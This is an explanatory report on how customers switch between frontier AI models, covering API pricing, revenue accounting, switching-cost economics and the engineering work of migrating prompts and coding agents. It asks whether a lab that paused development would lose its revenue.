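# Customer switching between frontier AI models and the revenue cost of falling behind

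## How frontier models are sold and what falling behind means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that train them, known as frontier labs, include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), and Google (Gemini). Training and running these models takes a lot of computing capacity. The labs pay for it, and for their staff, with money from investors and customers.

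Many of those customers can send the same work to a rival. How readily they do so matters for AI safety as well as for business. People who want labs to slow down often hear that a developer who paused alone would lose its customers, then its income, and then its place in the field. That claim depends on how buyers behave, and it could be true, false, or true only after several years.

### Calls, tokens and bills

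Businesses mostly reach these models through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. In each exchange, known as an API call, the customer's program sends a piece of text, the prompt, and the model returns text that the program uses directly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of two marketplaces for model use, compares this arrangement to infrastructure, in that the customer rents what it needs instead of training or running a model, and uses more or less of it from day to day. A customer that hasn't signed a spending commitment can stop making calls at any time.

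Labs count usage in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and quote prices per million tokens. They charge for four kinds. Prompt tokens are what the customer sends, and completion tokens are what the model writes back. Some models also generate reasoning tokens while working toward an answer. Cache tokens are parts of a prompt that the seller has stored from an earlier call. Demirer and colleagues explain that prices roughly follow the computing each kind needs. Output costs more than input because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer step by step. Reading from the cache costs least because it skips most of the computing.

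Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If a programming tool sends it 100,000 tokens of code and instructions and gets 5,000 tokens back, the input costs 80 cents and the output costs 20 cents, for a total of $1. If Anthropic already has 90,000 of those input tokens in its cache, it charges 20 cents per million for them (ModelIndex.ai, *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), and the same call costs about 30 cents.

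Even a discount that large ties customers only weakly to the supplier, because the caches in Anthropic's price documentation last five minutes or an hour, so a customer who leaves gives up very little stored value. Anthropic also charges half price for batch work, which doesn't need an immediate response, and 10% more for processing that stays in the United States, according to its price sheet, *Claude Model Pricing*.

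Public price lists make rival offers easy to compare, but the comparison is inexact. The industry has no common definition of a token, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) argues that US regulators should require one. Two labs can split the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens, and two models can use very different amounts of text to finish the same job. A model with a lower price per token may therefore cost more for the same job.

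### Three routes to the customer

A customer can open an account with the lab or buy the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's, where it probably already rents computers. It can also use the model inside another company's product, such as a coding assistant whose maker pays the lab.

Frontier models often have the same price whether the buyer goes to the lab or a cloud platform. ModelIndex.ai lists Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 from Anthropic and from each of the three big clouds. The routes differ in who chooses the model and which alternatives that person has available. Cloud platforms offer competing models in the same catalogue. Google, for example, sells Claude alongside its own Gemini. Anthropic gets more than 40% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Google and Amazon also hold stakes in Anthropic and supply it with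 computing capacity, as Rijo describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), so one company can be a lab's supplier, distributor, shareholder and competitor at once.

When a model is built into another company's product, that company can switch all its users to a different model at once, and they may never notice. *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, cites a Forbes report about Spellbook, which sells contract-review software. Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a legal product of its own. The move seems to have had little to do with Claude's quality, which suggests that customers also leave for reasons other than a better model elsewhere.

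Aggregators, a variation on the cloud route, put many labs' models behind one interface so that developers do not have to connect to each lab separately. OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, offers hundreds of models for a fee of around 5% and lets developers name a fallback model for use under set conditions. Researchers like it because it publishes usage counts by model. But its users chose a service built for switching, so they may well switch more than other buyers.

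### Who pays, and on what terms

Labs earn consumption revenue from metered use, mostly API calls, and subscription revenue from fixed monthly fees. An individual pays Anthropic $20 a month for its Pro plan and $100 or $200 for higher usage limits. Consumption made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's account of the company's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before listing its shares.

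Metered and subscription revenue would disappear at different speeds. Metered revenue drops on the day a customer redirects its API calls. A subscription runs until somebody cancels it, and an annual one usually runs until the end of its year. An analyst at Morningstar, in *How Anthropic makes money*, called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Some plans combine subscription fees with metered charges. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations starts at $20 per seat per month and adds all usage at API rates. If such a customer's staff gradually move to a rival's tool, Anthropic keeps receiving the seat fees but loses the usage revenue.

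The division between businesses and consumers is separate from the one between subscriptions and tokens, since a company can buy subscriptions for its employees and a hobbyist can buy tokens. Businesses pay more, as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) noted, and they accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026. OpenAI has the larger consumer audience, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. A finance department with a large token bill has much more reason to keep comparing models than a consumer on a flat fee, and some finance departments say openly that they will not settle on one lab. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios, because another lab could overtake the rest.

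### Annualised revenue and its pitfalls

Most public figures for the labs' sales are annualised revenue, or run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn* stresses that such a figure is a snapshot rather than audited annual revenue. There is no standard period. Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) says it can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI declined to tell the magazine how it calculates its run rate.

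More is known about Anthropic's formula, which reportedly multiplies the last 28 days of consumption sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes this description from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who got it from a person familiar with the matter.

The choice of period matters more when sales change faster. If a lab's sales grow by 10% a month, its last month times twelve is almost 10% higher than its last quarter times four. If sales shrink by 10% a month, the monthly figure is about 10% lower. A shorter period therefore reveals a loss of customers sooner, but one unusual month can distort the figure. Anthropic's figures show the gap between the two methods. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, times four, is $68 billion, while Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end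 of October.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for some sales through partners differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, a method called gross booking (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). OpenAI books some of its partner sales net, counting only the part it keeps, which is about 20 cents on the dollar according to Patience (*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, 2026). Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the sale and is responsible to the customer for the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud company as its sales channel, and its public S-1 still uses gross booking, according to Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic, First Read*, 2026).

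Net booking would lower Anthropic's total by less than the $100 example suggests. A source familiar with the company's finances told Axios the reduction would be 6 to 10%. If a little over 40% of revenue comes through the clouds, that implies the cloud companies keep about 15 to 25 cents of each dollar of sales.

Booking methods distort comparisons between labs much more than they distort one lab's own trend. If a lab lost a tenth of its sales through every sales channel, it would report a tenth less revenue under either method. The exception is a loss concentrated among cloud customers. Under gross booking, reported revenue would fall by the full price of the lost sales, even though the lab would have kept only part of that money.

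### The argument as a chain

The argument that a lab cannot afford to stop alone is that if it stopped shipping better models while its rivals continued, customers would leave, revenue would fall, and the lab could no longer pay for its computing capacity and staff. At least one lab, Anthropic, appears to reason this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and as making clear that it will not slow the pace of development on its own. Companies list risks freely in such documents, so the warning is better evidence of what Anthropic believes, or wants investors to believe, than of how customers would behave.

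Every step can fail while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each.

| Step | How it could fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab stops shipping better models | It still improves speed, price or the products built around an unchanged model | Comparison of different kinds of stop |
| Rivals carry on | They slow down as well, by choice or under law | Analysis of how rivals would respond |
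| Customers leave | Moving costs more than the better model is worth to them, or their work does not need it | Economic theory, engineering tests, buyer surveys, usage and payment records |
| Revenue falls | New customers, or heavier use by those who stay, make up for the departures | Payment records, quarters in which a lab fell behind, cases in which customers lost access to a model |
| The lab cannot pay its costs | It has cash in hand, willing investors or spending it can cut | Company accounts |

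A lab falls behind when its capability gap widens, even if its own model is as good as before. The capability gap is how far the lab's best available model trails the best rival model on the work a particular customer needs done. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play mostly use much less capable ones. Even at the 90th percentile of the tokens they studied, the model was well below the most capable one on sale. A gap that makes a software company switch models could therefore make no difference to a translation service. The study's data end in 2025 and come from two marketplaces, so the exact proportions may have changed.

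Customers who stay may also pay less. The price of capability that was state of the art in 2023 had fallen roughly a thousandfold by late 2025, according to the same study. A lab with a frozen model would face rivals offering the same capability at a lower price every few months. It could keep most of its customers and still lose much of its revenue to price cuts.

### Share, growth and level

Reports that a lab is "losing" can be about its market share, growth or total revenue, which can move in different directions. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on models and one lab takes 40% of that, or $40 billion. If the market triples to $300 billion the next year and the lab's share halves to 20%, its revenue rises by 50% to $60 billion.

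Revenue is share multiplied by market size, so a lab whose share halves loses no revenue if the market at least doubles. But if the market grows by only 20% the following year, to $360 billion, and the lab's share halves again to 10%, its revenue falls 40%, from $60 billion to $36 billion. Survey and usage data that report only shares would show the same proportional loss in both years.

A lab's revenue can also stop growing without falling. OpenAI's revenue run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of a new model.

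Lost growth can still leave a lab short of money, because labs order computing capacity before they have the customers to fill it. Anthropic typically signs its contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly liken its position to that of an airline, which pays for its leased aircraft from the day they arrive, full or empty. If a lab with $60 billion of sales had ordered capacity for $100 billion and its sales stayed at $60 billion, it would have a serious shortfall even though its revenue had not fallen. The revenue half-life, the time in which revenue would fall by half if a lab stopped improving its models, measures only the loss of existing revenue. A lab with a long half-life could run short of money well before that time was up if it had committed to paying for capacity to serve growth that never came.

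## What the economics of switching costs predicts

A customer whose lab has stopped improving has to weigh the value of a rival's better model against the cost of moving to it, which economists call a switching cost. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say a buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. By that definition, the weeks a company spent adapting its instructions to one model's quirks are a switching cost, but a programmer's general skill at instructing AI models is not, because it carries over to the new model.

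A buyer's investment in a seller can be equipment, a working relationship, time spent learning a product, or habit. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a buyer incurs once for each seller, from transactional costs, which it incurs with every switch. A company that has learned to use both Claude and GPT can switch between them without relearning either, but it incurs a transactional cost each time if switching requires a new contract.

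### Bargains, rip-offs and fat cats

The simplest model in this literature has two sellers, one customer and two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs either seller $10 per period, and switching costs the customer $3. In the second period, the rival can't profitably go below $10, so the incumbent can charge just under $13 and keep the customer. Both sellers expect this, so they bid the first-period price down to $7. The customer pays $20 in total, the same as without any switching cost. If both sellers charge the same price, the switching cost instead lets the incumbent keep the customer with a worse product, as long as that product is worth at most $3 less to the customer than the rival's.

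Labs publish one price list for old and new customers, although large buyers may negotiate. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) models two sellers in a market where new customers arrive every period and some old ones leave. In the model, switching costs raised prices and profits but also made the market more attractive to an entrant. When everyone pays the same price, a seller with many locked-in customers loses revenue on all of them if it cuts that price to attract newcomers. It therefore keeps the price high, and smaller rivals pick up the newcomers. Economists call this the fat-cat effect, and *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains that it tends to shrink large market shares and increase small ones. A leading lab might lose share this way even if every lab's model were equally good, unless its size gave it lower costs per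 customer.

A lab that had stopped improving would have a further reason to keep prices up. It would have to choose between harvesting (charging existing customers as much as they will pay) and investing (charging less now to win customers who will pay later). Sellers short of cash tend to harvest. Farrell and Klemperer cite research on supermarkets in which the most financially constrained chains raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. A lab that did the same could report healthy revenue for a while and then lose customers faster.

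Rivals can also pay customers to switch. Taylor (2003), in *Supplier surfing*, found that in subscription markets with three or more sellers, switchers get a price below cost while customers who stay pay a premium. Each dollar of discount for switching offsets a dollar of the customer's switching cost.

### Better for everyone, or better for some

Two products are vertically differentiated if all buyers agree which is better, and horizontally differentiated if they disagree. The economist Armin Schmutzler gives a simple test, which is whether both products would find buyers at the same price. If they would, the differentiation is horizontal.

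*On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) illustrates the difference with two shops on a road through a closed valley. If both shops stand among the houses, some households are nearer to each, so both shops have customers at the same price. If zoning rules push both shops past the last house, one beyond the other, every household is nearer to the first shop, and the second can sell only by charging less.

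The seller of a weaker product may have to discount it heavily. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models buyers who have the same tastes but different incomes. If the richest buyer earns three times as much as the poorest, and one product's quality is a quarter higher than the other's, its formulas give the better product's seller five out of six customers and about 20 times its rival's revenue. The weaker seller's revenue rises if the leader improves further, because the two products compete less directly and both sellers can charge more. When the richest buyer earns less than four times as much as the poorest, competition between the top two sellers pushes prices so low that nobody would choose the third-best product, even if it were free.

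That result is too harsh to apply literally to AI models. Shaked and Sutton assume that production costs nothing, but serving a large model takes expensive computing, so the best labs can't cut their prices to almost nothing. Buyers of AI also probably differ by much more than a factor of four in what they will pay. Both differences leave room for weaker, cheaper models. But a lab with frontier costs would gain little from competing in the cheap tier, where its rivals would include open models, which outside companies can host and sell. Demirer and colleagues found these to be about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar capability.

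Only horizontal differentiation lets a lab without the best model keep customers at full price. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, argues that this matters especially in AI, because better models come out many times a year and no lab can expect to always have the best one. Buyers may differ in how much they value speed, reliability, the amount of text a model can take in at once, or how well it works with a particular coding tool. They may also divide between open and closed models, since Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found much more switching within each group than between them.

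Fradkin also describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in heavy demand in the spring of 2025, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4%, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers may have valued something the test didn't measure, or they may have stayed because of the brand or the way their tools worked with Claude. Fradkin could not separate these explanations with the available data.

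Horizontal differentiation also protects a lab only up to a point. Buyers' taste for a particular lab's model does not grow just because rivals improve, so a widening capability gap can eventually outweigh it. Similarly, a household next door to one shop will still walk to the other if the difference in price or quality is big enough.

### A formula for staying or leaving

Economists often describe choices like this with the logit model. As Kenneth Train explains in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), the model splits the value of each option into a part the researcher knows and a part the researcher treats as random. For a customer deciding whether to stay with a lab, it gives:

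probability of staying = 1 / (1 + exp((gap − switching cost) / spread))

The gap is how much more the best rival model is worth to a typical customer than their current one. The switching cost is measured in the same units. The spread is how much customers differ in ways that the gap and switching cost don't capture. exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718.

If the switching cost and the spread are both 1 and there is no gap, the probability of staying is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The other 27% of customers leave because the rival suits them better, even though it is no better on average. At a gap of 1, the gap and the switching cost cancel out, and 50% stay. At a gap of 3, the probability of staying is 1/(1 + 7.39), or 12%. The table compares these results with those for a switching cost of 4 and the same spread.

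| Gap | Share staying, switching cost 1 | Share staying, switching cost 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 88% |
| 3 | 12% | 73% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 2% | 27% |

A lab that stops improving falls further behind whenever any rival releases a model better than the current best, so the gap depends on the progress of the whole field. Several labs take turns in the lead. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter in 2025 typically kept its place for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point.

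If each release adds one unit to the gap, the rows of the table are successive releases. With a switching cost of 4, the lab's losses grow from about 3 percentage points of its customers at the first release to 7 at the second, 15 at the third and 23 at the fourth. With a switching cost of 1, the lab already loses 23 points at the first release, and the fraction of remaining customers who leave still rises with each release, from 32% to 46% to 56%. Small losses in the first few months would therefore be weak evidence that a lab could safely stay behind.

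The spread measures horizontal differentiation. If the spread is close to zero, almost all customers stay until the gap exceeds the switching cost, and then almost all leave. If the spread is 3 instead of 1, and the switching cost is 1, about 34% of customers still stay at a gap of 3.

The formula is crude. It treats tastes as if customers had been assigned to labs at random, but many chose their lab because its model suited them, so probably fewer than the predicted 27% would leave if there were no gap. It also leaves out price, even though a price cut can offset part of the gap. A cut worth 2 units would reduce a gap of 3 to 1 and raise the share staying from 12% to 50%, but all of those customers would pay less.

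Customers' expectations are also missing. Farrell and Klemperer point out that buyers with switching costs respond more to a price cut they expect to last, and the same should be true of quality. A customer that expects its current lab to catch up next quarter may wait, especially if switching back later would also cost money. A customer that expects its lab to fall further behind has a reason to leave while the gap is still small.

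### Buyers with two suppliers

A buyer that multi-sources, or uses models from more than one lab at the same time, has already incurred much of the switching cost, because it has approved the second supplier and connected that supplier's models to its software. The formula then applies to each piece of work, with a switching cost near zero. At a gap of 1, the lagging lab keeps 27% of the work, compared with 50% when the switching cost is 1.

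When a customer buys from several labs, one lab may lose most of its revenue from that customer without losing the customer. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on models, $80,000 of it with one lab. If a rival pulls ahead and the company reverses the split, the first lab's wallet share (its part of that customer's model spending) falls from 80% to 20%. The lab loses three quarters of its revenue from the company but keeps it as a customer. The company can move the work back just as easily if the lab catches up, so multi-sourcing makes a temporary lapse both more expensive at first and easier to reverse.

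Buyers have reasons to add a second supplier even when they are happy with the first. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a second supplier strengthens a buyer's bargaining position by making its threat to leave credible. Using several suppliers can also help a lagging lab, since buyers can keep using its models for whatever they do best. But an approved supplier may get very little work. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models put more than 90% of their usage on one.

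Some customers build their software so that one model can easily replace another. This weakens lock-in for other customers too. When a lab cannot offer a lower price only to the customers who can switch easily, it has to keep the price low for everyone to avoid losing those customers. Farrell and Klemperer report a similar effect in telephony, where the largest US provider of toll-free numbers cut its prices substantially after customers gained the right to take their numbers to another company.

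Demand for portability also gives outside firms a reason to sell converters and shared interfaces, which customers who never planned to leave can then use too. OpenRouter and other aggregators already provide shared interfaces for AI models. Large buyers can push suppliers toward compatibility as well. In the late 1970s, US federal agencies used their purchasing rules to make mainframe manufacturers build systems compatible with their rivals'.

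### The case for growing lock-in

So far the switching cost has been a fixed number, but it may grow with use. Staff get used to a model and learn what it does well, and engineers connect it to more of the company's systems. If the switching cost rises by one unit for every unit the gap widens, the share of customers who stay doesn't change. It is 73% both with a gap of 0 and a switching cost of 1, and with a gap of 3 and a switching cost of 4. A lab that stopped improving its model could therefore keep most of its customers for years if their switching costs rose as fast as its rivals improved.

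Evidence from other markets gives this view some support. In research that Farrell and Klemperer describe on federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s, agencies tended to return to a previous vendor even after allowing for other reasons to choose it. A study of breakfast cereal put the average implicit cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Changing cereals requires no contract, training or engineering, so habit alone may strongly discourage switching. These estimates are rough, and Farrell and Klemperer criticise the studies for assuming that buyers ignore the future effects of their choices.

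Growing lock-in also protects only a lab's existing business. A new customer has no earlier investment to preserve, and an existing customer starting a new project may have little. In a fast-growing market, a lab could keep every customer and still end up with a small share.

The two views predict different things about quantities that researchers can measure.

| Measurement | If switching stays cheap | If lock-in grows with use |
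|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to move an established piece of work | Stays level or falls as buyers gain experience | Rises with months of use |
| Spending by firms with two approved labs after a rival's release | Moves to the better model within weeks | Barely moves |
| Departures after a rival's release | Old and recent customers leave at similar rates | Long-standing customers leave less often |
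| A lagging lab's prices | Must fall to keep existing work | Can hold for existing work |

Comparing old customers with recent ones can mislead, because the customers who have stayed longest are also likely to be the ones the model suited best. New customers' choices are a better test. If a lagging lab still wins new customers at full price, they probably value something about its model that benchmarks don't measure. Switching costs are the more likely explanation if its old customers stay while new ones go elsewhere.

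## What a customer must do to change models

The switching cost in the formula for staying or leaving is a single number that stands for the work of editing code, adjusting prompts, testing, and getting approvals. The amount of work depends mostly on what the customer has built. Switching is simple for a program that uses a model to label each incoming customer email as, for example, "refund" or "complaint". It is much harder for a coding agent, a program in which a model works on a software task for minutes or hours, reading files, running commands and checking the results.

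### Moving a simple call

To move the email program, an engineer opens an account with the new lab, gets an access key, and changes the web address (the endpoint) and the model name in the code. This takes little work. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied several thousand code changes in which open-source developers replaced models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had shut down. In applications that only sent prompts, the median change added six lines. Most of these developers stayed with the same lab, and moving to another can take more lines because labs format requests differently.

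The engineer then checks that the old prompt still works and that answers still arrive in the expected form. A program looking for the single word "refund" may fail if the new model puts the word in a polite sentence. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. Verint ruled out two open models from OpenAI because they couldn't reliably produce the structured output its software needed. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar problem until engineers added examples of correct output to the prompt.

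Running tests costs little, but someone has to supply the correct answers. If emails average 500 tokens, sending 1,000 of them to Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $4. Labelling them by hand, at 30 seconds each, takes more than eight hours. A company can reuse a test set from an earlier migration, but many developers seem not to have one. Fewer than 5% of the change descriptions in Kim's sample mentioned a test suite for the model's answers.

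Legal and security reviews may take longer than the engineering. Verint considered only models that had passed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing, cost and regional availability. A customer that doesn't want its text stored has to arrange that again with the new lab. OpenAI offers zero data retention for its newest models only to organisations it has approved, according to its *Using GPT-6.2*. Staff need almost no retraining because they see the same labels as before, but someone should check a sample of results for a few weeks in case the tests missed something.

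Verint moved this work away from Anthropic because of price and regional availability. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the replacement Anthropic recommended, gave more correct answers than any other finalist, but it cost more than most of them and wasn't available in three of the four regions outside the United States that Verint needed. Verint gave most of the work to Qwen3-32B and used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the service had to process files.

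### How well prompts carry over

Prompts can take months of trial and error to develop. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Amazon on prompts that extract details such as colour or screen size from product listings. Adapting these prompts by hand took about 60 person-days per model. An automated system that tried variations cut this to two days of human oversight, and its prompts did about as well as the experts'.

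Amazon would have lost little accuracy by skipping the adaptation. The team measured F1, a score that combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of true details the model finds. On text input, prompts reused word for word scored between 74.8% and 77.7%, depending on the model, and automatic adaptation added only about 0.5 to 1.5 points. It also tripled the cost of each request for the two Claude models. Venkataraman and colleagues found that descriptions of the task transferred reliably, while instructions about output format often needed changes.

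*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for adapting prompts automatically, reported larger losses. It tested prompts written for OpenAI's GPT-4o on other models. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that GPT-4o and o3, a stronger OpenAI model, solved on the first attempt in five test sets.

| Test set | GPT-4o | o3 with GPT-4o's prompt | o3 with adapted prompt |
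|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| MBPP | 79.8% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| APPS | 12.0% | 32.7% | 36.4% |
| xCodeEval | 37.0% | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| CodeContests | 5.5% | 48.6% | 56.4% |

On the three harder sets, a customer that switched to o3 and kept its old prompt would have got 77% to 85% of the available improvement. On the easy sets the available improvement was small, and a customer that kept its old prompt would have missed most of it or even done slightly worse. Keeping the old prompt did more harm when the new model was weaker. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, solved 68.7% of HumanEval with GPT-4o's prompt and 79.9% with an adapted one. Customers leaving a lab that has fallen behind would be moving to a stronger model, so the o3 results are more relevant to them.

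Newer experiments also find modest effects. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles on one model and tried them on others. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, improved significantly with prompts tuned for a different model. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, but the benefit of a borrowed prompt depended on the model receiving it. In a logical inference test reported in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of others by an average of 1.4%.

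Customers can't safely skip testing when they change models, because an occasional prompt fails completely on the new model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested prompts shortened for each of six small open models on the other five. Most still worked, but the one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five.

A newer model can also make new errors even when its average score is higher. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question 50 times per model. Even where the average score rose, by as much as 7.3 points, the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. A company whose customers depend on those answers would consider the newer model worse.

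### Moving a coding agent

Agents have more parts that depend on the model. In Kim's sample, the median change for an application with agents or tools added 63 lines across five files, about ten times as many lines as for a prompt-only application. In a smaller sample that two researchers checked by hand, the medians for agents and other complex applications ranged from 224 to 411 lines. That is still only days of work for one engineer, or less with an AI assistant. Writing the code is probably the smaller part of the cost of switching.

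An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured messages that trigger actions in the surrounding program, such as opening a file or running a test. Labs set different rules for these calls. GPT-6.2 can use tools only through OpenAI's Responses API, not the older Chat Completions format that many other suppliers also accept. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a program tries to force a tool call, according to Anthropic's migration guide, so customers switching to it must redesign any agent that relies on forced calls.

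Agents also build up a history as they work. OpenAI's Responses API can keep a model's earlier reasoning and feed it into later steps, but it drops that reasoning after certain model changes. The answers may then get worse, and the model may use extra tokens to repeat work. Anthropic has its own versions of these features, including one that summarises older parts of a long conversation. A customer can avoid much of this disruption by finishing existing tasks on the old model and using the new model only for new tasks.

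Switching models in the middle of a conversation had small effects that were hard to predict. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), switching from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-v3.2 during a series of questions about a text lowered the score by about 0.04, while switching from Gemini 3 to GPT-5-nano raised it by the same amount. Changing models also seems to have fairly little effect on how well agents follow their instructions. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared agents running on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models and found differences of 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points in how often they followed their rules under pressure.

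Prompt tuning matters more for agents than for simple calls. Wang and colleagues took a prompt tuned for OpenAI's o4-mini and used it with o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software problems. Adapting the prompt to o3 let the agent fix 27% more problems than reusing it unchanged. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the gain was 39%. On that test, the unchanged prompt did no better with o3 than the standard prompt, so a customer who reused it would have lost the benefit of the earlier tuning.

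Testing gets harder because one request can set off many model calls. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a business search tool that makes an average of 33 calls per user question. If a new model matched the old one on 99% of calls, and any failed call spoiled the answer, only about 72% of answers would be right. Tursio did much better. Its old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1, and they again passed every test after engineers rewrote them for GPT-4.1. Even so, a failure rate of 2% or 3% was enough to break the automated checks the company runs before releasing new software.

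A coding agent can read a company's source code and run commands, so the safety review has to cover what the agent may change as well as what text it sends outside the company. Programmers must also learn how much detail the new model needs, when it stops to ask for permission, and which mistakes it tends to make. They learn this on the job and probably work more slowly at first. If their coding tool supports several labs' models, they keep the same screens and commands and may be able to switch by choosing another model from a menu.

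Agents can also do much of the migration. OpenAI supplies instructions that let a coding agent move a customer's application to GPT-6.2, and 43% of the code changes in Kim's sample listed an AI assistant as co-author. A customer could use an agent in the same way to prepare a move to a rival's model.

### Tools that make switching cheaper

The simplest aid to switching is a shared request format. Many labs and hosting companies accept requests in the Chat Completions format, so a customer can often change supplier by replacing the API address, key and model name. This works best for plain text. As the GPT-6.2 example shows, the shared format may not support the newest agent features, and a customer that uses only the features common to all suppliers gives up some of each model's strengths.

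A gateway goes further and translates requests from one format into those of many labs. OpenRouter is one, and companies can run the open-source program LiteLLM themselves. In Kim's sample, only 3% of the migrations took place in code that already used a gateway or something similar, and 94% involved editing source code because the developers had written the model's name directly into it. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the change smaller, but the raw median was higher in code that had one (20 added lines) than in code that didn't (8), perhaps because people who install gateways have larger applications.

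Gateways can also automatically send a request to a second model when the first fails or is too slow. To rely on this fallback, the customer has to test the second model and get it through review in advance. The customer can then make the second model its first choice by changing a setting.

Cloud catalogues mostly reduce the paperwork of switching. A company that already buys Claude through Amazon can try another lab's model there under the same account and bill, and often under security arrangements it has already approved. It still has to do the engineering work, and a particular cloud may not offer all of a model's features or make it available in every region.

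The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Anthropic published it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A company can write one connector for its customer database and use it with any compatible agent, when it might otherwise have to write separate code for each lab's agent. This removes one of the larger investments that would tie an agent to one lab, although a new model may use the same tools less skilfully.

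The EU's Data Act makes switching slightly easier. Since September 2025, it has given customers of "data processing services" the right to leave at no more than two months' notice and take their data with them. From January 2027, providers may not charge them for switching. The Act defines these services as on-demand access to shared computing resources, which arguably covers a model API. But a customer that pays by the call can already leave at any time and usually has little data stored with the lab, so the law helps more with long contracts and hosted agents. It can't remove differences in how models respond to the same prompt.

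### Whether agents lock customers in

Some investors and analysts think switching is getting harder. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and so has an interest in the answer. They conclude that switching costs are rising, because many companies still use older OpenAI models that "work well enough". But a company that keeps an old model because it does the job may be able to switch easily and have no reason to, since the capability gap on that job is close to zero.

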